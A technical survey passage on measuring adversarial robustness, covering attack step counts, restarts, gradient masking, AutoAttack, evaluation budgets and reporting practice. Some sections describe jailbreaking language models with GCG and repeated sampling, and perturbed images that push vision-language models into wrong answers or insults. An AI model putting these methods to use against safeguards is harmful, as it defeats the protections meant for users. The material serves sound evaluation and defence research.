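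Both retests ran the standard attack for longer without changing the loss, so this case is good evidence for the value of extra steps. Engstrom and colleagues' plots for single images showed that the attack took more steps on the defended network than on an ordinary one but still succeeded. The penalty slowed the search without removing the adversarial examples, and at a bound of 16 both networks had roughly 0% robust accuracy.

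The short test also ranked the defences in the wrong order. With 10 steps, the released network scored 6 points higher than one that Mosbach and colleagues had trained only on perturbed images, but with the strongest attack it scored 13 points lower. They found that logit pairing helped somewhat in other cases. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network with the penalty kept 10.7% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network without it.

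### When the starting point matters more

Mosbach and colleagues also tested logit squeezing, a method from the same paper that penalises large logits and needs less computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one 40-step search left the network with 70.6% accuracy. One search with 200 much larger steps left it with 39.0%, and repeating that search from 10,000 starting points left it with 5.0%. The additional starting points lowered accuracy by 34 points, slightly more than the 31.6 points from changing the number and size of the steps.

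The losses that the repeated searches reached show why. For some images, most starting points led to a low peak in the loss, and only a few led to an adversarial example. If one starting point in 1,000 works, a single search will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 searches will almost certainly include a success. The repeated searches took 2 million gradient evaluations per image. Nobody ran a single search of that length for comparison, but one that reached a low peak would probably have stayed there.

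### Gradient masking

A longer search helps only if the gradient points in a useful direction. Some defences make the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on perturbation size set in the defences' original papers.

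One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how masking works. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the filled and empty parts of a thermometer. With 10 levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds (0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.6). The row stays the same if the value rises to 0.69, but at 0.71 the seventh digit becomes a one.

The encoding is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps at the thresholds. Its gradient is zero on the flat parts, so ordinary projected gradient descent would leave the pixel unchanged, however many steps it ran. But the attacker can still change the encoding, because with thresholds 0.1 apart and a bound of 0.031, about 62% of pixel values are close enough to a threshold to cross it.

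"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" introduced an attack designed for encoded values, because ordinary gradients fail on them. The paper reported 80% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained against seven steps of this attack. However, images perturbed using a different network lowered accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who can compute gradients through the target should do at least as well as one who can't.

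Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward computation but replaced each jump with a gradual ramp in the backward computation, so the attack could again use the gradient to choose which way to move each pixel. This reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of a similar network that Mądry and colleagues had trained without the encoding. Extra steps help again once the gradient is usable, and the attack often needs more of them than usual because the ramp is only an approximation, which makes each step slightly wrong.

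This retest changed the gradient and probably also the number of steps. Pintor and colleagues list the same defence as an example of too few steps, because the inventors' attack ran for only seven. Running that attack for 1,000 steps would show how much of the 50-point fall is due to the number of steps.

### Random defences and a parallel with training data

Other defences change the input at random before classifying it. One of the nine resized each image by a random amount and padded it with zeros at a random position, which gives about 12,500 possible patterns. Its inventors optimised perturbations against a small fixed set of these patterns and still measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible.

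Athalye and colleagues concluded that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. When they instead drew random patterns throughout the search, accuracy fell to 0.0%. The attack has to work on patterns it hasn't seen, so the patterns play the same role as training examples do for a shared perturbation. More steps on the same few patterns wouldn't have fixed the overfitting.

Another random defence switches off some of the network's units. The attack on it averaged 10 gradients at every step, which multiplied the compute by 10 and reduced accuracy to 0% at the usual bound of 0.031.

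### How often more steps are the remedy

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 later defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all the inventors had already tested their defences against attacks designed for them, so off-the-shelf tools alone don't explain why those tests missed the weaknesses.

The researchers sorted the weaknesses into six themes. Using too few steps falls under a broad theme that also covers using too few restarts or the wrong search algorithm. This theme applied to five of the 13 defences, and was the only theme for just one, which was based on making several networks disagree. More often, the original attack had left out part of the defence or used a poor loss. Some losses matched success so poorly that an attack could reach the best possible value and still fail, a problem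 that more steps cannot correct.

Pintor and colleagues turned these lessons into six automatic checks:

| What the check detects | How it detects it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate it in the backward computation |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over the randomness |
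| Discarded success | The search found an adversarial example but returned something else | Return the best perturbation |
| Incomplete search | The loss was still improving at the end | Take more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The perturbation fools a simplified copy of the network but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a size bound | Change the loss |

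Only the fourth calls for a longer search. It takes the best loss reached so far at each step, $\hat{L}^{(i)}$, and compares the improvement over the last 10 of $n$ steps with the improvement over the whole run:

$$D = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}.$$

The check marks the search as unfinished if $D$ is at least 1%. For example, if the loss improved by 1.5 in total and by 0.03 in the last 10 steps, $D$ is 2% and the attack needs more steps.

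This check works well for short attacks but less well for long ones. If the loss improves by the same amount at every step of an $n$-step search, $D$ equals $10/n$. A 100-step search then scores 10%, but a 2,000-step search scores 0.5% and passes, despite improving just as steadily. Making the window a fixed share of the run would avoid this. A search that is stuck also passes, which is why the other checks are necessary. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

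### AutoAttack

Choosing a step size, a loss and a search length for every defence leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no such choices:

- One 100-step search with the cross-entropy loss, using a step size that adapts during the search.
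- Nine 100-step searches of the same kind with a different loss, each aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong labels.
- Nine 100-step searches for the smallest perturbation that produces one of those labels.
- A random search that uses the network's class scores but no gradients, limited to 5,000 queries.

An input counts as broken if any of these attacks succeeds. The first two attacks take up to 1,000 gradient evaluations per input. The gradient searches differ in their losses and target labels, and none repeats the same objective from a new starting point.

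The adaptive step size starts at twice the bound. In a 100-step search, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. This lets the attack explore the permitted range with large steps before refining the result with small ones.

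A search planned for 1,000 steps therefore explores for longer than one planned for 100, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Its loss at step 100 would underestimate what the shorter search can achieve. Croce and Hein found that, with a fixed step size, the loss instead levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small. They consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

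Their second loss avoids the shrinking gradient of cross-entropy, which can round to zero when a network is extremely confident. The new loss divides one difference between class scores by another:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the network much more confident but changes neither its decisions nor this loss.

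One CIFAR-10 network had 81.3% accuracy on clean images. The cross-entropy search reduced this only to 79.7%, while the searches with the new loss reduced it to 41.2%. In a separate test on the same network, Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy loss and 100 steps but divided the scores by a constant. That change alone made the attack much stronger, so the original attack wasn't weak because its search was too short.

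Across 43 networks, projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size lowered average robust accuracy further than the ordinary version at its best settings, by 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 points with the new loss. Both versions ran for the same number of steps. Switching from cross-entropy to the new loss lowered accuracy by 4.4 points with the ordinary method and 5.5 with the adaptive one. As in several of the attacks on audio and vision-language models, the choice of loss made more difference than the details of the search.

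AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. For the remaining network, the original paper had used 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradient evaluations per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that paper's result with far less computation.

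k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, had one of the largest falls in robust accuracy. A slight change to the input can change which outputs are kept, so the gradient is a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away. The defence's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. The two gradient attacks that maximise a loss reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, while the search for the smallest perturbation did not lower accuracy. The random search, which uses no gradients, left 20.4%, and all four attacks together left 18.5%.

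Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, which is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' argument that nobody can fully automate attacks on new defences. RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defended networks, lists the best known robust accuracy next to the figure measured with AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

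### Networks trained on perturbed images

Adversarial training, or training a network on perturbed images, has held up much better than the other defences. Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the published accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack later reduced it from 47.0% to 44.0%. Its 100-step cross-entropy search alone reached 44.8%, so the rest of AutoAttack lowered the accuracy by less than 1 further point.

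Mosbach and colleagues give a rough convergence curve for their own adversarially trained networks. The numbers in brackets are the calculated gradient evaluations per image.

| Images and bound | One short search | One longer search | Longer search, many starting points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 76.5 | 95.2% (40) | 92.7% (200) | 88.0% (2,000,000) |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 16.0% (10) | 7.6% (400) | 6.7% (40,000) |
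| Tiny ImageNet, 16 | 25.5% (10) | 19.5% (400) | 16.3% (40,000) |

On MNIST, 50,000 times as much compute lowered accuracy by 7 points, whereas the same three attacks lowered the logit-squeezing network's accuracy by 66 points. On CIFAR-10, the last hundredfold increase in compute lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. After a few hundred steps, extra compute made fairly little difference to these results.

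The first few hundred steps did, however, cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than half, at a bound twice the usual size. The short searches used the same number and size of steps as the attack in training, so the networks had been trained against almost exactly this test. The longer searches used more and larger steps, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

Whether a change counts as small also depends on the measure. On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell by 7.2 percentage points, from 95.2% to 88.0%. The network classified 98.9% of clean images correctly, so the share of all images that the attack broke nearly tripled, from 3.7% to 10.9%.

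### Robustness measured in steps

Search length is an issue again in research on inference compute, the computation a model does while answering. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made a model more resistant to many text jailbreaks. It helped much less against attacks that used perturbed images, which still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested the same question with stronger, white-box attacks on three vision-language models. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had a little and Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had a lot. The attacker perturbed a photograph to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, such as "Cube" for the shape of a football. The researchers used a simple method to add inference compute: they repeated a correct description of the object up to five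 times in the prompt and instructed the model to rely on the text if it conflicted with the image.

The researchers counted the steps until the attack succeeded, and stopped it after 100. These are averages over 12 combinations of image and question:

| Model | Bound | No description | One | Three | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
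| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 16 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra inference compute helps most when the model is already fairly robust. The table supports this for attacks of up to 100 steps, but three things remain unknown because no longer attacks were run.

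The result doesn't show whether the failed attacks would have succeeded with more steps, because an attack that needed 110 steps and one that could never work both count as failures. The step size of 0.1 may also have been too coarse at the smaller bounds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 16/255 allows a range only 0.126 wide, and one step would cross most of it.

The cap of 100 steps may also distort the averages. In a variant of the experiment with 24 runs per setting, one average is 98.6 with a standard error of 1.4. One success at about step 66 and 23 failures recorded as 100 would give exactly these figures. If the researchers recorded failures this way throughout, averages that include failed attacks are only lower limits. For example, if four of the 12 runs behind the 63.2 had failed and each really needed 500 steps, the true average would be about 197. In the same variant,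 FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 levelled off at 84 to 90 steps with one or more descriptions, at a bound of 8. That could be a real limit to the benefit or just an effect of the cap.

The third unknown is whether the benefit would survive a longer attack. A separate 300-step experiment by McDonald and colleagues gives some idea. The attacker tried to make the models repeat an insult written in the image, with or without an instruction to ignore such text. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model resists better. For FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, the instruction raised this loss by 1.8 after 100 steps but by only 0.2 after 300, so a 100-step test would have missed most of the decline. For Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, the gain was 7.7 after 100 steps and 8.7 after 300. Each figure averages only two runs. One attack on LLaVA-v1.5 hadn't succeeded by step 100 but had by step 300.

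Athalye and colleagues object to this kind of measure in principle, arguing that a model isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, and that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps isn't meaningful. Adversarial logit pairing also slowed attacks without stopping them. The Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 results are somewhat more convincing, because successful attacks had to make the ball look like a cube instead of adding faint noise, and it looked more like a cube when the prompt included the description. Running the same attacks for several thousand steps and reporting the share that had succeeded at each point would show whether the extra inference compute prevents attacks or only delays them.

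## Dividing an evaluation budget between steps, restarts and test inputs

An evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time must test fewer inputs to run a longer attack on each. A short attack tends to bias the estimate of robust accuracy upward. A small test set makes the estimate noisy, because the result varies with the inputs chosen. Testing more inputs reduces the noise but not the bias.

### The bias and noise calculation

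Let $p$ be the robust accuracy, $n$ the number of test inputs and $b$ the amount by which the attack overstates robust accuracy. If the evaluator draws the inputs at random, the average squared error is approximately

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Suppose the evaluator has a budget of one million gradient evaluations, $p$ is near 50%, and each input gets one search. The overstatements in this table are illustrative assumptions. The last column is the root mean squared error.

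| Test inputs × steps | 95% margin from sampling | Assumed overstatement | Typical total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 × 100 | ±1.0 points | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |

The two designs do about equally well here. If the longer attack still overstates robustness by 0.3 points, it does better only when the shorter attack overstates it by more than about 1.5 points.

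A design between these two may beat both. Suppose the bias halves whenever the number of steps, $T$, doubles, so that $b = c/T$ for some constant $c$. With a budget of $B$ gradient evaluations, $n = B/T$, and the error is smallest at

$$T = \left(\frac{2c^2B}{p(1-p)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the bias is 1.5 points at 100 steps, the best design uses about 260 steps on 3,800 inputs and has a typical error of 1.0 points. Under this rule, an evaluator with eight times the budget should double the steps and quadruple the inputs.

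Real attacks may not follow this rule, and some bias doesn't depend on the number of steps. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested ten leading CIFAR-10 defences with 100-step searches. With the usual cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy was 2.2 to 6.9 points higher than with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. Their own attack maximises the difference in probability between the most likely wrong label and the correct one, and changes its objective and step size during the search. With the same 100 steps, it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all ten defences. An evaluator should therefore choose the loss and update rule before dividing the budget, because a poor choice can cause more bias than extra steps will remove.

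The margins in the table describe how well a result predicts accuracy on new inputs. If the evaluator only wants the accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, testing all of them eliminates sampling error but not the bias.

### Spending more on the inputs that survive

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop attacking an input once the network misclassifies it, which can't change the result. Suppose a network gets 150 of 1,000 inputs wrong before the attack, 350 break after 20 steps on average, and 500 survive all 100 steps. The attack then takes 57,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 100,000 if every input got all 100 steps.

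A further saving is to run the expensive attack on a random sample of the survivors. Take the same budget of one million and the same assumed biases as in the table:

- Run 100 steps on 5,000 inputs, which takes at most 500,000 gradient evaluations. About 51.5% of the inputs survive.
- Choose 500 survivors at random and run 1,000 steps on each, which takes another 500,000. About 97.7% of these survive again.
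- Multiply the two rates to get 50.3%, an estimate of what the longer attack would have left on all 5,000 inputs.

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.8 points, half that of either design in the table. The first stage reduces the noise, and the second measures how much the short attack missed.

Adaptive AutoAttack, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, chooses survivors by how close they are to breaking. For each image, it computes the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label. The network fails when this difference becomes positive. The attack works as follows:

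- The first restart pushes each image's class scores in a random direction to get a varied starting point, then runs 25 steps.
- The attack records which of these directions led to adversarial examples, and favours similar ones when it chooses later starting points.
- Before each new restart, it ranks the images by the score difference and discards those furthest from breaking. The discarded share rises by 10 percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, then more slowly to 97%.
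- Each restart runs 5 more steps than the previous one, up to 50.

To check whether the ranking was useful, the researchers attacked five networks for 2,000 steps and tracked the images on which the attack eventually succeeded. These images were in the top 60% of the ranking after 100 steps, and later in the top 5% or even 0.1%. Discarding the lowest-ranked images therefore lost few successes.

On each of 47 defended networks, Adaptive AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average. It used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The reduction in backward passes better reflects the savings in gradient evaluations, because AutoAttack's gradient-free search can account for nearly two thirds of its forward passes on a strong CIFAR-10 defence.

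The attack saved less on four defences whose original papers had overstated robustness by 23 to 77 points, cutting backward computations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. An evaluator who budgets for the average saving could therefore run out of compute on the defences that most need a thorough test.

Better starting points accounted for more of the improvement than discarding images did. In a separate test with 500 steps per image, ordinary projected gradient descent left the defence Feature Scatter with 53.0% accuracy. Better starting points lowered this to 38.1%, and discarding images lowered it further to 36.7%. On three other defences, discarding images lowered accuracy by at most another 0.14 percentage points.

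Adaptive AutoAttack stops attacking the images it discards and counts them as robust, so its result is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. This approach suits an evaluator who wants the lowest upper bound for a given budget, while a random sample of survivors is better for estimating how much a short attack has missed.

### One long search or several restarts

For each surviving input, the evaluator can spend the remaining steps on one long search or on several short ones. If a short search succeeds on an input with probability $q$, at least one of $r$ independent restarts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^r$. With $q = 0.2$, at least one of ten restarts succeeds 89% of the time, so a single search ten times as long is better only if it succeeds more often than 89% of the time. If the short searches always stop before they reach an adversarial example, $q$ is zero and restarts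 do not help.

Xie and colleagues compared the two options at a fixed total of 100 steps per image. The table shows robust accuracy for three of the six networks they tested.

| Network | 1 search of 100 steps | 2 of 50 | 5 of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 67.72% | 67.80% | 68.18% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 54.41% | 54.45% | 54.68% |
| ConvNeXt-S, ImageNet | 49.74% | 49.75% | 49.97% |

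One long search worked best on all six networks, but it beat five short ones by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the short searches, because the attack normally spends its first 25 steps on a simpler objective and the researchers don't say how they shortened this stage for a 20-step search.

These networks had all been adversarially trained. Restarts mattered far more on the logit-squeezing network that Mosbach and colleagues attacked, lowering its accuracy by 34 points. A reasonable order is to add steps until the attack's success rate stops rising, then add restarts on the inputs it hasn't broken. If the first few restarts break almost no further inputs, the evaluator can use the rest of the budget to test more inputs.

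### Averaging over a randomised defence

Attackers often average the gradients from several random draws before each step when a defence changes the input or the network at random. On a fixed budget, averaging over 10 draws leaves a tenth as many steps. Using a smaller step size has the same effect as averaging, as long as the underlying gradient hardly changes over the ten steps that replace one averaged step. For example, if one draw gives the correct sign for only 54% of gradient entries, averaging 10 draws raises this to about 62%. One averaged step then moves each entry in the right direction by 0.25 of a step size on average. Ten unaveraged steps use the same number of gradient evaluations and move it by 0.8. They also add about three times as much random movement, so the ratio of useful to random movement is roughly the same.

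In line with this, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most stochastic pre-processing defences lack enough randomness to withstand even standard projected gradient descent. They therefore doubt the common assumption that randomness invalidates attacks designed for deterministic defences. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) also found that averaging did not strengthen the attack on its own random defence.

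Other experiments favour averaging:

- *DRIFT* (2025) attacked a random defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. At a bound of 1 on the pixel scale, going from 5 to 10 draws lowered robust accuracy by 4.8 points, and going to 20 lowered it by another 1.1. At a bound of 8, the second doubling still lowered it by 6.3.
- *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that 5 draws improved transfer substantially over one. Using 10 added little but greatly increased the running time, because the extra draws didn't fit into memory together.
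- *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested attacks that use a network's outputs instead of its gradients. Averaging 5 or 10 outputs helped even with the total number of queries fixed, and so with 5 or 10 times fewer updates.

Only the last of these directly compares averaging with extra steps. *DRIFT* kept the number of steps fixed, so averaging 20 draws used four times the compute of averaging 5. A longer search without averaging might have done as well. Averaging may matter more for a gradient-free attack because a noisy output can make the attack accept a bad change or reject a good one.

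*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used checklist, suggests a test to run before trying either averaging or a longer search. The evaluator fixes the random draw and confirms that the attack works, then gradually restores the randomness. If the attack fails even with the draw fixed, neither addresses the real problem.

### Sampling more replies from a language model

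A language model usually chooses its words at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and a harmful reply the next time. An attacker can use compute to improve the prompt or to sample more replies. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off by counting floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), because an optimisation step and a sampled reply require very different amounts of computation.

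One study tested five existing attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One optimisation step took as much compute as generating 35 to 392 replies of 256 tokens, depending on the attack. A step of GCG, which adds tokens to a request and changes them to make the model start complying, took as much compute as 92 replies. The standard GCG test generates one reply, which takes less than 0.01% of the test's total compute.

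The table shows the share of requests for which GCG elicited at least one harmful reply. The bottom row gives the calculated compute, in units of the compute needed to generate one reply.

| Model | 5 steps, 50 replies | 250 steps, 1 reply | 250 steps, 50 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 7% | 2% | 11% |
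| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" version | 4% | 4% | 52% |
| Cost | 510 | 23,001 | 23,050 |

Attacks with 5 optimisation steps and 50 sampled replies did at least as well on every model as attacks with 250 steps and one reply, using about a forty-fifth of the compute. Optimisation still mattered on the deeply aligned Llama 2, where sampling 50 replies instead of one achieved little after 5 steps but raised success from 4% to 52% after 250.

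Sampling more replies to a prompt raises the chance that at least one is harmful. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 1.5% of the time, 50 replies include at least one with 53% probability. Beyer and colleagues found that sampling 100 to 200 replies took the least compute to match the harm from the standard tests. For higher levels of harm, the best number was close to 500, the most they tried. At equal compute, sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

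Success within 50 replies and success in one reply are different quantities, so these gains don't show that the standard test was inaccurate. Success within 50 replies matters more when people can try repeatedly. The automatic judge's errors also accumulate over repeated replies. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, 39% of requests would appear to succeed within 50 replies even if the model never produced anything harmful. Beyer and colleagues chose a judge designed to make few such errors and checked some of its verdicts against human labels.

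The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. Gemma 3 1B resisted GCG better than Llama 3.1 8B by 17 points with one reply, but did worse by 8 points with 50 replies. With 100 requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the 17-point difference is fairly convincing, but the 8-point difference could be due to the choice of requests.

### When many test inputs matter

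Some questions need many test inputs, however strong the attack:

- **Rare failures.** If an attack breaks none of 1,000 inputs, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a million inputs, the limit is about 3 in a million.
- **Differences between groups.** CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images in 100 classes. The margin for one class is therefore about ±10 points when robust accuracy is near 50%.
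- **Close rankings.** Suppose two models have robust accuracies of 57% and 56% and give different results on 10% of inputs. If the evaluator tests both on the same inputs, the margin on their difference is about ±2 points with 1,000 inputs and ±0.6 with 10,000. With separate inputs for each model, it would be more than twice as wide.

Current tests often use too few inputs to rank models with similar scores. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. This gives a margin of error of about ±3 points for scores near 50%, which is enough to detect large differences between models.

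Running more random trials is a poor way to find failures that an attacker can search for. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. A search can find such a failure directly, so extra inputs are most useful for learning which kinds of input are vulnerable.

Xie and colleagues ran the largest test, on a million captioned web images they called CC1M. The images had no class labels, so they counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's original prediction, right or wrong. They ran 100-step attacks on five leading ImageNet defences. More than 59% of predictions survived on ImageNet but less than 19% did on CC1M, and the networks ranked differently on the two datasets.

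The 40-point fall must come from the kind of images used, because the number of images can't explain it. At a rate of around 17%, a random sample of 10,000 CC1M images has a margin of error of only ±0.7 points, so it would have revealed the same problem. Many of the web images probably show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which could make the original predictions easier to change. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch, but they describe the fall as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation.

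They estimated that AutoAttack would take several months on the full collection and ran it on 10,000 random images instead. These are the shares of predictions that survived, apparently on the same 10,000 images for both attacks:

| Network | 100-step attack | AutoAttack | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-L | 16.54% | 16.30% | 0.24 |
| Swin-B | 16.64% | 16.54% | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 16.92% | 16.78% | 0.14 |
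| MixedNUTS | 17.40% | 16.64% | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt-L, modified | 18.00% | 17.58% | 0.42 |

With a million images, the sampling margin is less than ±0.1 points. The faster attack overstated robustness by at least that much on every network, and the amount varied enough to reverse the order of ConvNeXt-L and MixedNUTS. This bias made the extra precision from most of the million images useless for ranking these networks. The faster attack took 3% of AutoAttack's time, so an evaluator could run it on every image, then run AutoAttack on a random sample of those the network still classified correctly.

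### What an evaluation should report

A reader needs enough information to judge both the bias and the noise. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues covers most of what matters for the bias. For a per-input attack, the evaluator should report:

- **Success against the number of steps, until the curve is flat.** Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the steps to check that success no longer rises. Like Athalye and colleagues, they doubt that a low limit on steps reflects a realistic attacker. If the attack plans its step sizes around the length of the search, the doubled search has to start from the beginning.
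- **Restarts and random seeds.** The checklist suggests at least 10 random starting points, at least once, to see whether they change the result.
- **The total number of gradient evaluations.** This should include restarts and averaging, and allow for inputs on which the search stopped early. Forward-only queries need a separate count.
- **The number of test inputs, how the evaluator chose them, and the sampling margin.** A range such as 50% ± 3 covers only the noise, so the report should say that the bias comes on top.
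- **Accuracy against all the attacks together, as in AutoAttack.** Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy may leave only 45% together, because they break different inputs.
- **The loss, the step size and the other settings, and how the evaluator chose them.** Releasing the model and code lets others try a stronger attack.

The doubling test gives a rough estimate of the remaining bias. If the bias halves with each doubling, the remaining bias equals the amount the last doubling removed. For example, if doubling the steps lowered accuracy from 52% to 51%, further steps would probably lower it by about one more point in total. If doubling the steps breaks none of 500 surviving inputs, the same test would probably break fewer than 0.6% of similar inputs. However, a search that is stuck because of gradient masking also passes the test. Carlini and colleagues warn that ineffective defences can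 satisfy the whole checklist, and Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they attacked.

When one perturbation is shared across inputs, testing it on more inputs takes little compute, so the evaluator can usually use a large test set and should divide the rest of the compute between longer searches and repeated ones. If the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single run has a standard error of at least 10 points, however many inputs it is tested on. Averaging five runs reduces this to about 4.5 points.

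An evaluation should report the number of training examples $N$, the number of steps and passes, the batch size, and the results of every run. It should also report success on both the training examples and unseen inputs at several points during the search, so that readers can see whether the attack needed more steps or more data.
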